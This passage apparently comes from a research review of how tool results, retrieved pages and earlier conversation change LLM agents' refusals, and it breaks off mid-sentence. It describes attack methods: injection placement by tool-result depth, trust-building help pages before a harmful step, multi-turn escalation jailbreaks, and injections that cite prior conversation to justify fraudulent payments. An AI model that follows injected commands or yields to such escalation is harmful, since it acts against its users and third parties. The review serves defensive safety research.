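An injection can also become less likely to succeed when more steps come before it. In Rashidi's test of GPT-4o-mini, an overt command succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when it appeared in the first tool result, four when it appeared in the second, two in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. Rashidi calls the command's position the *injection depth* and identifies it as the dominant risk factor.

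Twelve of the 18 successful attacks (67%) came from the first tool result. Rashidi concludes that cleaning only that result would deal with those attacks for a fraction of the work of cleaning every result, but did not test this defence. (Coincidentally, the agent also obeyed in 12 of the 18 runs where it read the command in the first result.) The 67% also depends on having tested each position equally often, whereas a real attacker can choose the position. Attackers who knew that a company cleaned only the first result would aim for the second. In the four file-handling tasks, the second position already worked better for the attacker, with three successes against two.

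Every task needed at most three tools, so the agent rarely reached a command in the fourth or fifth result. The choice of model mattered more than the command's position, according to the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not carry out the attack at any position. When the command was in the first tool result, it called no tools in nine of 20 runs and ignored the command in the other 11.

Even when GPT-4o-mini did read the command, it obeyed less often at later positions, in two of seven runs at the third position and none of five after that. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results establish what the task is about, so a late command looks out of place. Harmless steps would then protect the agent, which is the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect. The numbers are very small, and longer tasks may differ in other ways. The two findings are still compatible, because the harmless steps in Rashidi's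 runs belonged to the user's task, while the harmless request in the 2024 experiment came from the attacker and arrived together with the harmful one.

### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the harmless-request effect on 2026 models, perhaps partly because researchers usually collect attacks as single texts. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and classified each sample by how its text is constructed. They deliberately ignored the order of turns and labelled each turn of a longer attack separately, so their scheme has no separate entry for a harmless request followed by a harmful one, such as a sum followed by a theft.

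The closest test is in *The Long Con on the Web*, from November 2026. An agent working on a business task finds a website that gives useful instructions, and the agent can confirm that each one works. The last page presents a harmful action, such as sending a signed letter to an outside company, as a required step. The researchers built 56 simulated business settings and varied how many useful instructions came before the harmful one. They counted the attack as successful in a setting if at least one of two attempts worked.

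Without prior help, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of settings on Codex with GPT-5.5 and in 37.5% on ZCode, another coding agent, with GLM-5.3-Flash. After five pieces of help, the rates rose to 85.7% and 67.9%, respectively. The same help also increased the effectiveness of two existing injection methods by 27 and 30 points on ZCode, but only by 9 and 18 points on Codex.

This is good evidence that harmless early content can still matter a great deal on recent models. It does not replicate the 2024 experiment, because the help was useful and closely related to the task, while the sum in that experiment was neither. The help also did not work by itself. When the researchers kept all five pieces of help but removed the policy language from the final page, success on Codex fell to 12.5%, lower than with the complete final page and no help.

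The researchers describe the agents' behaviour as trust-like, but agents that receive more help have also read more of the attacker's text and are further along in the task when the harmful step appears. An experiment could better test whether trust in the source is responsible by having one website provide the help and an unrelated one provide the harmful instruction.

Newer models were not always safer. The full attack succeeded in 25.0% of settings with GLM-5.1 and 67.9% with the more recent GLM-5.3-Flash, which checked less and worked faster. The harmless part of the attack would also work outside a laboratory. When the researchers put only the genuine help pages on the public web, ZCode found the intended page in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43.

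In ordinary chat, an innocent first exchange can instead make a model less likely to comply with a later request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine current models for opinions they often refuse to give, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves a particular accusation. Having the models first answer a neutral factual question on the same topic lowered compliance in all nine, by 17.8 percentage points overall. For GPT-5 mini, compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%.

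Jordan notes that Meincke and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on the same version of GPT-5 mini. When they began with a scripted exchange in which the model had already complied with an earlier request, the share of objectionable requests it did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. The two studies used different requests and scoring methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the content of the first exchange matters, and that a first exchange does not help an attacker merely by being harmless. Neither study involved tools or text from a third party, so they provide limited evidence about agents.

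## Experiments with genuine, harmless documents

Several research groups have given models genuine documents that no attacker has altered, while the user openly makes a harmful request. If a model refuses less often with the documents than without them, the cause must be the documents or the way they reach the model.

### Early results from 2025

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. They tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them.

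Harmful passages explain only a small part of this. Two models checked the retrieved paragraphs and found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of five. With the other sets, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A paragraph counted as unsafe only if both of the models checking it agreed, so some harmful passages may have remained in the "safe" sets.

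An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful material from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. A single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to raise the unsafe rate further.

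A low rate of unsafe answers did not always mean that a model was safe. Gemma-7B gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with safe documents than with none, but it was bad at using documents and refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it was given.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested agents that run their own searches. On one set of unsafe prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with access to Wikipedia and 55% with web search. Adding safety reminders to the Wikipedia agent's instructions raised its refusal rate to 84%. In a separate test on Llama 3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds added little.

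These results show that search weakens refusals, but they don't show that harmless text does. Yu and colleagues don't describe any screening of the retrieved pages, and in one of their examples, an agent answering a question about self-harm opened a page on cutting designs into skin. They also write that agents often behaved less safely than "uncensored" models, which have had their refusal mechanism removed. This is true of some of their bias tests, but on both sets of harmful requests, every open-model agent in the main comparison refused more often than the uncensored version of its model. An additional Llama 3.2-3B agent, which retrieved Wikipedia passages by similarity of meaning, refused less often than the uncensored model on one set (36% of requests, compared with 54%).

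The drop in refusals was also smaller in larger models. With Wikipedia access, the refusal rate on the same unsafe prompts fell by 31 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and by six points in the largest (27 billion).

### One page, delivered in three ways

In these early experiments, adding documents also changed the model's instructions and sometimes gave it a tool. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026) separated some of these factors with a test framework called AgentREVEAL. It paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with 1,405 real web pages. The pages ranged from warnings against the behaviour to pages that directly supplied what the user wanted. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

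| Condition | What happens | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The user makes the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Tool call | The user gives a web address and makes the request, then the model fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |
| Inline | The user's message contains the page's text, followed by the request | 2.47 |
| Fetching first | The user asks for the page, the model fetches it, and only then does the user make the request | 2.44 |

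All three ways of delivering the page raised the mean score. In the tool-call condition, 47.1% of answers scored 3 or more, compared with 28.7% without a page. These figures include pages with harmful instructions, so they don't measure the effect of harmless text alone. They still allow a fair comparison of the three delivery methods, because each used the same pages.

### Why fetching first lowers harm

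Seven of the eight models gave less harmful answers when the fetch came before the harmful request than when the two came together. This fits poorly with a simple step-by-step account such as the foot-in-the-door effect, in which complying with a harmless request to fetch a page should make a model more likely to comply with the harmful request that follows.

The inline condition tests that account more directly, because the model has not complied with anything before the harmful request. Its mean score was 2.47, almost the same as the 2.44 for fetching first. Four models scored higher with fetching first and four scored lower. On average, carrying out a harmless step added nothing to the effect of having the page in the context.

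Nawal and colleagues attribute the higher score in the tool-call condition to what they call *commitment bias*. When the harmful request and the web address arrive together, fetching the page is already a first step towards fulfilling the request, and the model is then less likely to refuse. Fetching the page does not commit the model to anything harmful if the user asked only for the page. Nakash and colleagues similarly suggest that agents seldom re-examine an action once they have planned it.

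The researchers tested other explanations on six of the models, using the pages that came closest to fulfilling the requests. Fetching the page first lowered the mean score by 0.29 points. Sending a greeting before the usual combined request lowered it by 0.10, so an extra turn could explain about a third of the difference. Inserting an unrelated question between the page and the harmful request lowered the score by another 0.11, but a second question lowered it by only 0.02, so the page did not steadily lose influence as the conversation went on.

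The models may also have refused more often in the inline and fetching-first conditions simply because the harmful request came last, so they had just read it when they answered. In the tool-call condition, the page came between the request and the answer. The greeting test cannot rule out this explanation, because the page also came after the request in that test.

Fetching first did not make the models less useful. The average accuracy of seven models on 94 trivia questions rose from 68.5% to 85.0%. But fetching first was only a partial remedy, because the mean harmfulness score remained well above 1.80, the mean without a page.

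### Pages that warn against the request

Most surprisingly, when a tool call fetched a page opposing the harmful behaviour, such as a safety warning or fact-check, the mean score was 25% higher than with no page, at 2.25. Nawal and colleagues call this the *Safe Source Paradox*. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after it fetched a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building and recording such threats.

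The 25% is an increase in an average score on a scale that starts at 1, not an increase in the number of requests models complied with. The effect was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly lower with a warning page than without one. The paper's confidence intervals for the individual models suggest a smaller effect. Their midpoints average about 0.26 points, or 14% of the score without a page, compared with 0.45 points in the main results.

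Nawal and colleagues also tested six commercial models, all from 2025 or earlier. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, DeepSeek-V3's by 0.22, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, on the grounds that the warning pages usually discussed enforcement rather than the requested work. On those requests, the pages lowered the scores of four models by 1.75 to 3.38 points.

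The researchers suggest that a warning page can make a harmful answer more likely because any page on the subject activates related knowledge that the model already has, whether or not the page warns against harm. In cases where warning pages had raised the scores of two Qwen models, the pages scored about 2 on the harmfulness scale and the answers scored above 4, so most of the harmful material must have come from the models.

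Nawal and colleagues tested whether the subject mattered by replacing each page with one unrelated to the request. The mean score across all kinds of page fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. For warning pages, it fell from 2.25 to 1.70. The replacement pages were about cash-machine malware, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, so a page had to be relevant to the request, not just about a sensitive subject, to raise the score.

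In another test, they kept the warning but replaced the words specific to the harmful subject with neutral ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated the probability that an answer would begin with a refusal:

| What the model had read | Probability of a refusal |
|---|---|
| No page | 83% |
| The warning page | 18% |
| The warning page with neutral words | 65% |
| An unrelated article of the same length | 77% |

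The last row suggests that the page's length was not the main cause. But the test used only requests for which the warning page had already raised the harmfulness score, so almost any change to the page might have undone some of the effect. The test with replacement pages is better evidence because its requests were not selected this way.

### Related and random documents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) made a similar comparison and reached a more cautious conclusion. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. The table gives the share of responses that contained the specific harmful information.

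| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three guard models also judged by majority vote whether each response was unsafe. By this measure too, all five models were safest with random articles. With related articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe responses as with no documents, or fewer. Phi gave slightly more. Only Qwen gave clearly more, although it supplied the specific information hardly more often.

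At first sight, this contradicts the Safe Source Paradox. But three models appear in both experiments, and their results broadly agree:

| Model | Effect of warning pages in AgentREVEAL | Effect of related articles in RAG-Safety-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Score rose by 0.93 | More unsafe responses |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score rose by 0.17, not statistically reliable | About the same or fewer |
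| Gemma-3-12B | Score fell by 0.05, not statistically reliable | About the same or fewer |

Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from which models were tested. Four of the eight models in AgentREVEAL belong to the Qwen2.5 family, including three of the five that showed a reliable effect.

The low rates with random articles need careful interpretation too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer only from the documents, and many responses stated that the documents did not contain the information. For example, when asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on safety grounds if it had no documents, but with random articles it replied that the documents were about gardening. Both replies are harmless, but only the refusal is a safety response. The same instruction may also have hidden some of the effect of related articles, which did not contain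 the answer either. However, An and colleagues found little difference between models that could use their own knowledge and models told to use only the documents.

The benchmark is a weak test of length because the random articles could be much shorter than the related ones. In the example record that the researchers published, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the related ones about 33,900. The article containing the answer is a better comparison because it has about 9,200 characters in that record, close to the random total. Articles containing the answer produced by far the most harmful responses, so content mattered much more than length at these sizes.

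### Tool results and repeated requests

The experiments so far mostly used small or old models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both released in spring 2026. The models received harmful questions about images, such as how to pickpocket a person in a photograph. In one condition they responded directly, and in the other they could use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text and run code on the image. The experiment used no outside documents, so any added text came from examining the user's own picture.

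With tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose for all 11 models, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest increase, from 38.7% to 51.3%. Takehi and colleagues separately compared Gemini 3 Flash with Google's agentic version of it and found a rise from 33.1% to 48.2%.

One proposed cause is *context dilution*, in which the harmful request makes up less of the context, and has less influence on the answer, as tool results accumulate. Among requests that the models had refused without tools, failures became more common as the number of tool calls increased. This is weak evidence for dilution, because the models chose how many tools to call. A model that is about to refuse has little reason to keep examining the picture, so the same correlation could appear even if the tool results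 had no effect.

Their second test is more informative. After the last tool result, they showed the model the original image and question again, without mentioning safety, and asked for a new answer. Failures fell for every model, by 7.6% on average. If this is a relative change, it amounts to about three percentage points, or half of the increase that came with tool use. Repeating the request restored some refusals but not all. Part of the improvement may also have come from the second attempt, because they discarded the model's first answer. They could have measured that part by asking for another answer without repeating the question.

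Takehi and colleagues also gave the models a fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged image. The failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for a working zoom tool, so new information from the tool did not explain the weaker refusals. The models may still have been affected by the extra material, starting work on the request, or the instruction to use tools.

### Relevance, dilution and task framing

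Relevance is the best supported of the proposed explanations. When Nawal and colleagues replaced relevant pages with unrelated ones and left the instructions unchanged, the increase in harmfulness disappeared. But relevance does not weaken every model's refusals, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B show.

Dilution could explain why repeating the request helps, and why harmfulness was lower when the request came after the page. It cannot be the whole explanation, because an unrelated page also pushes the request further back. In AgentREVEAL, fetching the page before the request removed only about a quarter of the increase in harmfulness that came with the tool call, even though the request was then the last thing the model read.

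An et al. and Yu et al. suspected that documents change the *task framing*, so that a model treats a harmful request as a job of finding and summarising information. This is plausible, because safety training may contain few examples of that kind. AgentREVEAL's prompts also encouraged this framing, since the user asked for an answer "based on" the page whenever there was a relevant one. The same wording had no such effect with an unrelated page, so the wording alone was not responsible.

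Relevance and framing may work together, since only a relevant page gives the model something to summarise. An experiment could separate their effects by placing a relevant page in the context and then making the harmful request without referring to it. Neither AgentREVEAL nor RAG-Safety-Bench includes that condition. Takehi and colleagues tried shorter instructions, and tool use still raised the failure rate by 3.8 points. But the shorter instructions still told the model to use tools to answer, so they did not remove the framing.

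### Filtering genuine pages

One could try to filter out relevant pages that can weaken refusals. Nawal and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the guard model that An and colleagues used. Given only the page, it flagged 18.8% of the warning pages and 39.4% of the pages that directly supplied what the user wanted. Failing to flag a warning page is hardly an error, because the page contains nothing harmful.

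They then gave the guard model each page together with the request, using only the warning pages and the most harmful ones. It flagged 86.1% of these pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests without a page, so adding the page made detection worse. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, the guard model flagged only 35.0% of the pairs, which shows that it was reacting mainly to the request.

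Checking the model's answers worked better. In the tool-call condition, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1%, compared with 3.6% for answers given without a page. But its false-positive rate was 21–25%, compared with 7–9% without a page. Shortening the pages was less effective. In six models, summaries reduced the average increase in harmfulness from 0.92 points to 0.58, and selecting the most relevant passages reduced it only to 0.88. Both methods keep the text closest to the harmful subject.

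### What carries over to a third-party attacker

In all of these experiments, the user wants the harmful result. A third party would gain little by publishing a harmless page that makes a model more willing to help such a user, because the user could supply a relevant page themselves. The researchers also measured mostly written answers, so the results provide little evidence about harmful tool calls such as payments.

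An agent may reject a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page for a different reason, simply because it came from a tool result. A relevant page might weaken this resistance too, but none of these experiments tested that. The closest evidence is from *The Long Con on the Web*, where useful instructions closely related to the task made a later harmful step more likely to succeed. Those instructions came from the attacker's own website, so their effect may have depended on the agent's trust in the source as well as their relevance.

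In the supplier case, paying an invoice is an ordinary request, so there is no refusal for a relevant page to weaken. A guard model that is good at recognising harmful requests would not help either.

Repeating the user's request could help against some injections by reminding the agent of its actual task, which might make an unrelated command stand out. It would not help the agent spot the false account number, because the employee's request to pay the supplier is the same whether the number is right or wrong. Repeating an earlier safety rule just before the payment, such as never paying a changed account without a phone call, is more promising, provided the agent still has a record of the old number.

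## Experiments on the length and content of earlier conversation

In the experiments with genuine documents, irrelevant pages did not weaken refusals, so extra text alone does not seem to be dangerous. But an agent's context usually holds more than documents. By the time a harmful request arrives, it may contain hours of earlier requests, tool calls and replies. This history made models refuse more often in some experiments and much less often in others.

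### Ordinary tasks before a harmful request

The best evidence that earlier conversation can strengthen an agent's safety response comes from SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents), a benchmark that Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) introduced in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. It has 16 simulated environments, including a bank account, an email program and a patient records system. Each environment has five scenarios, and each scenario has five harmful requests, for a total of 400 requests. In the bank environment, the ordinary tasks include checking the balance and paying an electricity bill, and one harmful request is to set up payments into a Ponzi scheme.

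The agent received each harmful request after completing 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, which used the same tools and were unrelated to safety. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the whole run and judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful action or intended to. The safety rate is the share of runs in which the agent did neither.

All seven open models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, and Gemma 4 26B from 82.9% to 91.8%. Llama gained 33 points from the first task, while Qwen3-4B gained less than two and then improved slowly. Sun and colleagues call the low starting level the *cold-start safety gap*. Models that started lower generally gained more, so the effect may be small in models that are already good at refusing.

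### Requests, replies and empty turns

To find out which part of the history mattered, the researchers replaced the user's requests, the agent's replies or both. The table gives the average safety rate of the seven models after 20 turns.

| Earlier conversation | Mean safety rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Real requests, real replies | 72% |
| Real requests, empty replies | 71% |
| Real requests, short agreeable replies | 81% |
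| Real requests, random text as replies | 85% |
| Empty requests, real replies | 62% |
| Random text as requests, real replies | 64% |
| Random text on both sides | 62% |
| Empty on both sides | 54% |

Compared with empty turns on both sides, adding only the requests raised the rate by 17 points, and adding only the replies raised it by eight. Sun and colleagues therefore credit the task requests more than the agent's own behaviour. This holds on average, but Qwen3.5-9B was safer with random requests and real replies (73%) than with real requests and empty replies (60%). Adding 20 empty turns lowered Qwen3-4B's rate from 44% to 36% and Qwen3-30B's from 60% to 50%, although they conclude that any preceding context helps.

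The two highest rates in the table are partly misleading. After 20 tasks with agreeable replies and no tool calls, agents tended to answer in plain text instead of using their tools. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 79% to 50%. An agent that calls no tools can't do much harm, so some of the apparent safety may be inaction. The main result doesn't have this problem, because real tasks with real replies left average accuracy on two tool-use tests almost unchanged.

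Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ordinary tasks activate a more cautious "agent persona." The ordinary tasks might also make a harmful one stand out, much as Rashidi suggested for commands that arrive late in a task.

They also examined the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token, at the start of each response to a harmful request. After they reduced these to two dimensions, a straight line separated safe from unsafe outcomes with more than 90% accuracy. With no earlier tasks, most requests fell on the unsafe side, and the same requests moved across the line as the number of tasks grew. The outcome is therefore largely predictable before the agent has written anything. The analysis is weaker as an explanation of the effect, because more points will lie on the safe side of such a line whenever more outcomes are safe, whatever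 the reason.

### A warm-up before deployment

Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks, and leave these in its history, before users get access. The benefit extended to two other benchmarks. Completing twenty tasks first raised the average safety rate by 23 points on AgentHarm, which consists of openly harmful tool-use tasks, and by eight points on Agent-SafetyBench, where the risks are less obvious. Inserting the requests without any replies takes less work but is less reliable, and it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's safety rate on AgentHarm from 65% to 49%.

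A warm-up also has to compete with simply telling the agent to be careful. The researchers tried adding two sentences to the agent's instructions, telling it to prioritise user safety and refuse harmful requests. Averaged over the seven models, the safety rates on SODA were:

| Instructions | No earlier tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 72% |
| With the safety instruction | 66% | 87% |

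The paper stresses that the instruction does not close the cold-start gap, which is true for six of the seven models. But the instruction alone came within four points of the 20-task warm-up in five models and beat it in a sixth, Qwen3.5-9B. Only Llama-3.1-8B benefited far more from the warm-up than from the instruction. Combining the two worked best.

The warm-up can presumably help only while it remains in the context, and software that shortens long histories might remove it. A developer would also need to use trusted data in the warm-up tasks. If the tasks read live web pages or real emails, outsiders could write part of the history meant to make the agent safer.

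### A user who keeps asking

Persistent pressure had the opposite effect in an experiment by Salmani and Lewis (September 2026). *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested three open models in ordinary chat, without tools. The experiment started from two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the original aim, and the guard model Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

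In the short conversations, the researchers generated two replies to each message, then two follow-ups to each reply, and so on, producing 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Many paths share their early messages, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent paths would. For the long conversations, the researchers sampled 2,500 paths without branching for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies at three points.

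| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall around the third or fourth turn. Salmani and Lewis count both speakers' messages as turns, so this is as early as the model's second reply. About 70% of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply, and the rest happened over the next 45 replies.

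Salmani and Lewis warn that they have not shown that length causes the decline, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated pressure and the model's earlier concessions all increase together. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful later in the conversations while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the latest message alone does not explain the decline, but a follow-up question can look innocent and still pursue the original aim. The study also used only two harmful requests and one automated judge, and the surrounding conversation may have influenced the judge's labels.

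*SafeMT* (2025) gives some support from a different setting. In its conversations about images, harmful answers became more common as the number of turns rose from two to eight.

### Conversations designed to weaken refusal

Gradual escalation as a deliberate technique goes back to Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024. Later experiments have tried to find out what the earlier turns contribute.

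Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, built conversations in which a model took on a professional role and received softened versions of a harmful request. Within seven turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with 74% of the requests and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 96%. Both are older models. Removing the conversation history lowered the failure rate of Llama-3-8B by about 25 percentage points.

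Their most useful test kept the final question the same and changed only what came before it. Reordering the earlier scenes reduced compliance, as did removing some of them. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, particularly when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening scene. This is direct evidence that the earlier conversation affects the answer, which Salmani and Lewis's design could not provide.

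The change was also abrupt. Li and colleagues measured activity along a refusal direction, a pattern inside Llama-3-8B associated with refusing. This activity was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the constructed conversation, and close to zero by the third. However, the first turn also changed the wording of the request and introduced the role, so the drop is not an effect of the conversation history alone.

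Refusals earlier in a conversation can make a model more or less safe. Sun and colleagues filled the earlier conversation with 20 harmful requests and refusals. Safety rates on SODA rose to between 90% and 99%, but Qwen3-30B's safety rate on AgentHarm fell from 63% to 22%. Llama-3.1-8B also began to refuse 15% of ordinary tasks. In Jordan's chat experiments, an earlier refusal on an unrelated subject clearly lowered later compliance in five of nine models and made no clear difference in two. It raised compliance by 17 points in Claude Opus 5 and 11 points in Claude Opus 4.5.

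*MEEA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated low-risk exposure. It is named after the *mere exposure effect* in psychology, in which people come to like things they encounter repeatedly. An automated system wrote a series of mild questions that moved closer to a harmful subject and revised them according to the model's answers. The attack succeeded in 94.7% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 95.6% on GPT-4. When the models received only the final message, the rates were 51.5% and 53.3%.

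The earlier turns therefore added over 40 points, but this probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the system wrote the final message to follow the others and it may have made less sense alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that openly toxic messages tended to trigger stronger refusals, which fits the idea that the content of earlier turns matters more than their number.

They describe the process as a gradual decline in the model's vigilance, which they track with a "margin":

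margin = 1 − T − ½(Sₚ + Sᵣ)

T is the toxicity of the response, and Sₚ and Sᵣ are the similarity of the prompt and the response to the harmful goal. The researchers call the margin a heuristic, and it is a weak measure of vigilance. For a completely harmless response (T = 0), the margin is 0.8 if both similarities are 0.2, but 0.4 if both are 0.6. The attack is designed to move the conversation closer to the harmful subject, so the margin falls even if the model has not become more willing to help.

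### Length without conversation

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to AgentHarm tasks and measured how often agents refused. With random tokens placed after the request, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to the main text. GPT-5 still refused most requests.

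Length alone therefore did not consistently raise or lower refusal rates. More refusals also did not necessarily mean better judgement. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% with the same filler, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Random tokens are also a poor imitation of an agent's normal history.

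### Why the results differ

The experiments varied different things:

| Experiment | Earlier turns | Final harmful request | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Ordinary tool tasks | Stated once, by the user | Stronger |
| Salmani and Lewis | Repeated pursuit of a harmful aim | Changes as the user adapts | Weaker |
| Li and colleagues | A role and related scenes | The same in the history test | Weaker, unless the history contains a refusal |
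| Zhang and colleagues | Mild questions approaching the subject | Written to fit the earlier turns | Weaker |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | None, only filler text | Stated once, by the user | Differs by model |

The most likely explanation for the different results is the content of the earlier turns. In SODA, these turns are unrelated to the harmful request, while in the three experiments that found weakening, they lead towards it. Differences between models cannot fully explain the results, because Gemma 4 26B had opposite results in two of the experiments. Its safety rate rose by nine points after 20 ordinary tasks, but fell by 47 and 48 points by the sixth reply to a persistent user. Llama-3.1-8B also became safer in SODA and less safe after Zhang and colleagues' questions.

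However, an earlier exchange on the same subject is not enough to weaken refusals. In Jordan's experiments, all nine models were less likely to comply after answering a neutral question on the subject. Refusals may weaken only if the earlier turns establish a role, extract small concessions or repeat the harmful aim. Jordan notes that the experiments did not include a harmless first exchange on an unrelated subject, which would have matched SODA more closely.

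The starting levels also differ. Safety can only fall in a model that gives safe replies 100% of the time, but it has little room to fall in one that acts safely 6% of the time. Tools may account for part of this difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused AgentHarm requests less often when they had tools available, and less often still when the task was to use them. Ordinary tasks might therefore restore some of the caution that models lose when they get tools, without making them more cautious than they are in chat.

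Tool results could also have opposite effects depending on whether they come before or after the harmful request. In SODA, the request comes after all the ordinary material, so it is the last thing the agent reads before responding. In Takehi and colleagues' experiments with images, tool results came between the request and the answer, and refusals weakened. With tools, 52% of refusals began by describing the picture, and the share that began with a direct refusal fell from 56% to 37%.

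### An experiment with injected content

None of these experiments on refusal included text from a third party. In SODA, the user writes both the ordinary tasks and the harmful request, and in the chat experiments the user, or a researcher playing one, controls the whole conversation. Someone who can edit only a web page cannot write the user's messages or delete the agent's earlier refusals.

To decide the matter for injected content, an experiment would have to vary the ordinary tasks and the benign injection independently, and then present the same opportunity for harm:

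| | No ordinary tasks | 20 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | p₀₀ | p₀₁ |
| Benign injected content | p₁₀ | p₁₁ |

Each p is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the harmful action. The injection's effect is p₁₀ − p₀₀ in a new session and p₁₁ − p₀₁ after 20 warm-up tasks. Suppose p₀₀ = 40%, p₁₀ = 60%, p₀₁ = 15% and p₁₁ = 35%. The warm-up would have made the agent safer overall, but the injection would still add 20 points. If p₁₁ were 15% instead, the warm-up would have removed the injection's effect.

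The experiment should include harmful actions that look ordinary, such as paying a supplier whose account number is false. All of SODA's threats are requests that a safe agent should refuse, so greater caution helps. Twenty routine payments might not make an agent question a fraudulent 21st, and could even make it seem more normal.

There is no sign that anyone has published this experiment, but some come close. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLure*, gave an attacker read-only access to a harmless five-message conversation. The attacker then wrote one injection that cited a detail from it, such as a failed transfer, as a reason for an unauthorised action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, this succeeded in 33.8% of cases with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard injections. (The abstract gives 67.4%, which the results table lists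 as the share of user tasks completed during the attack.)

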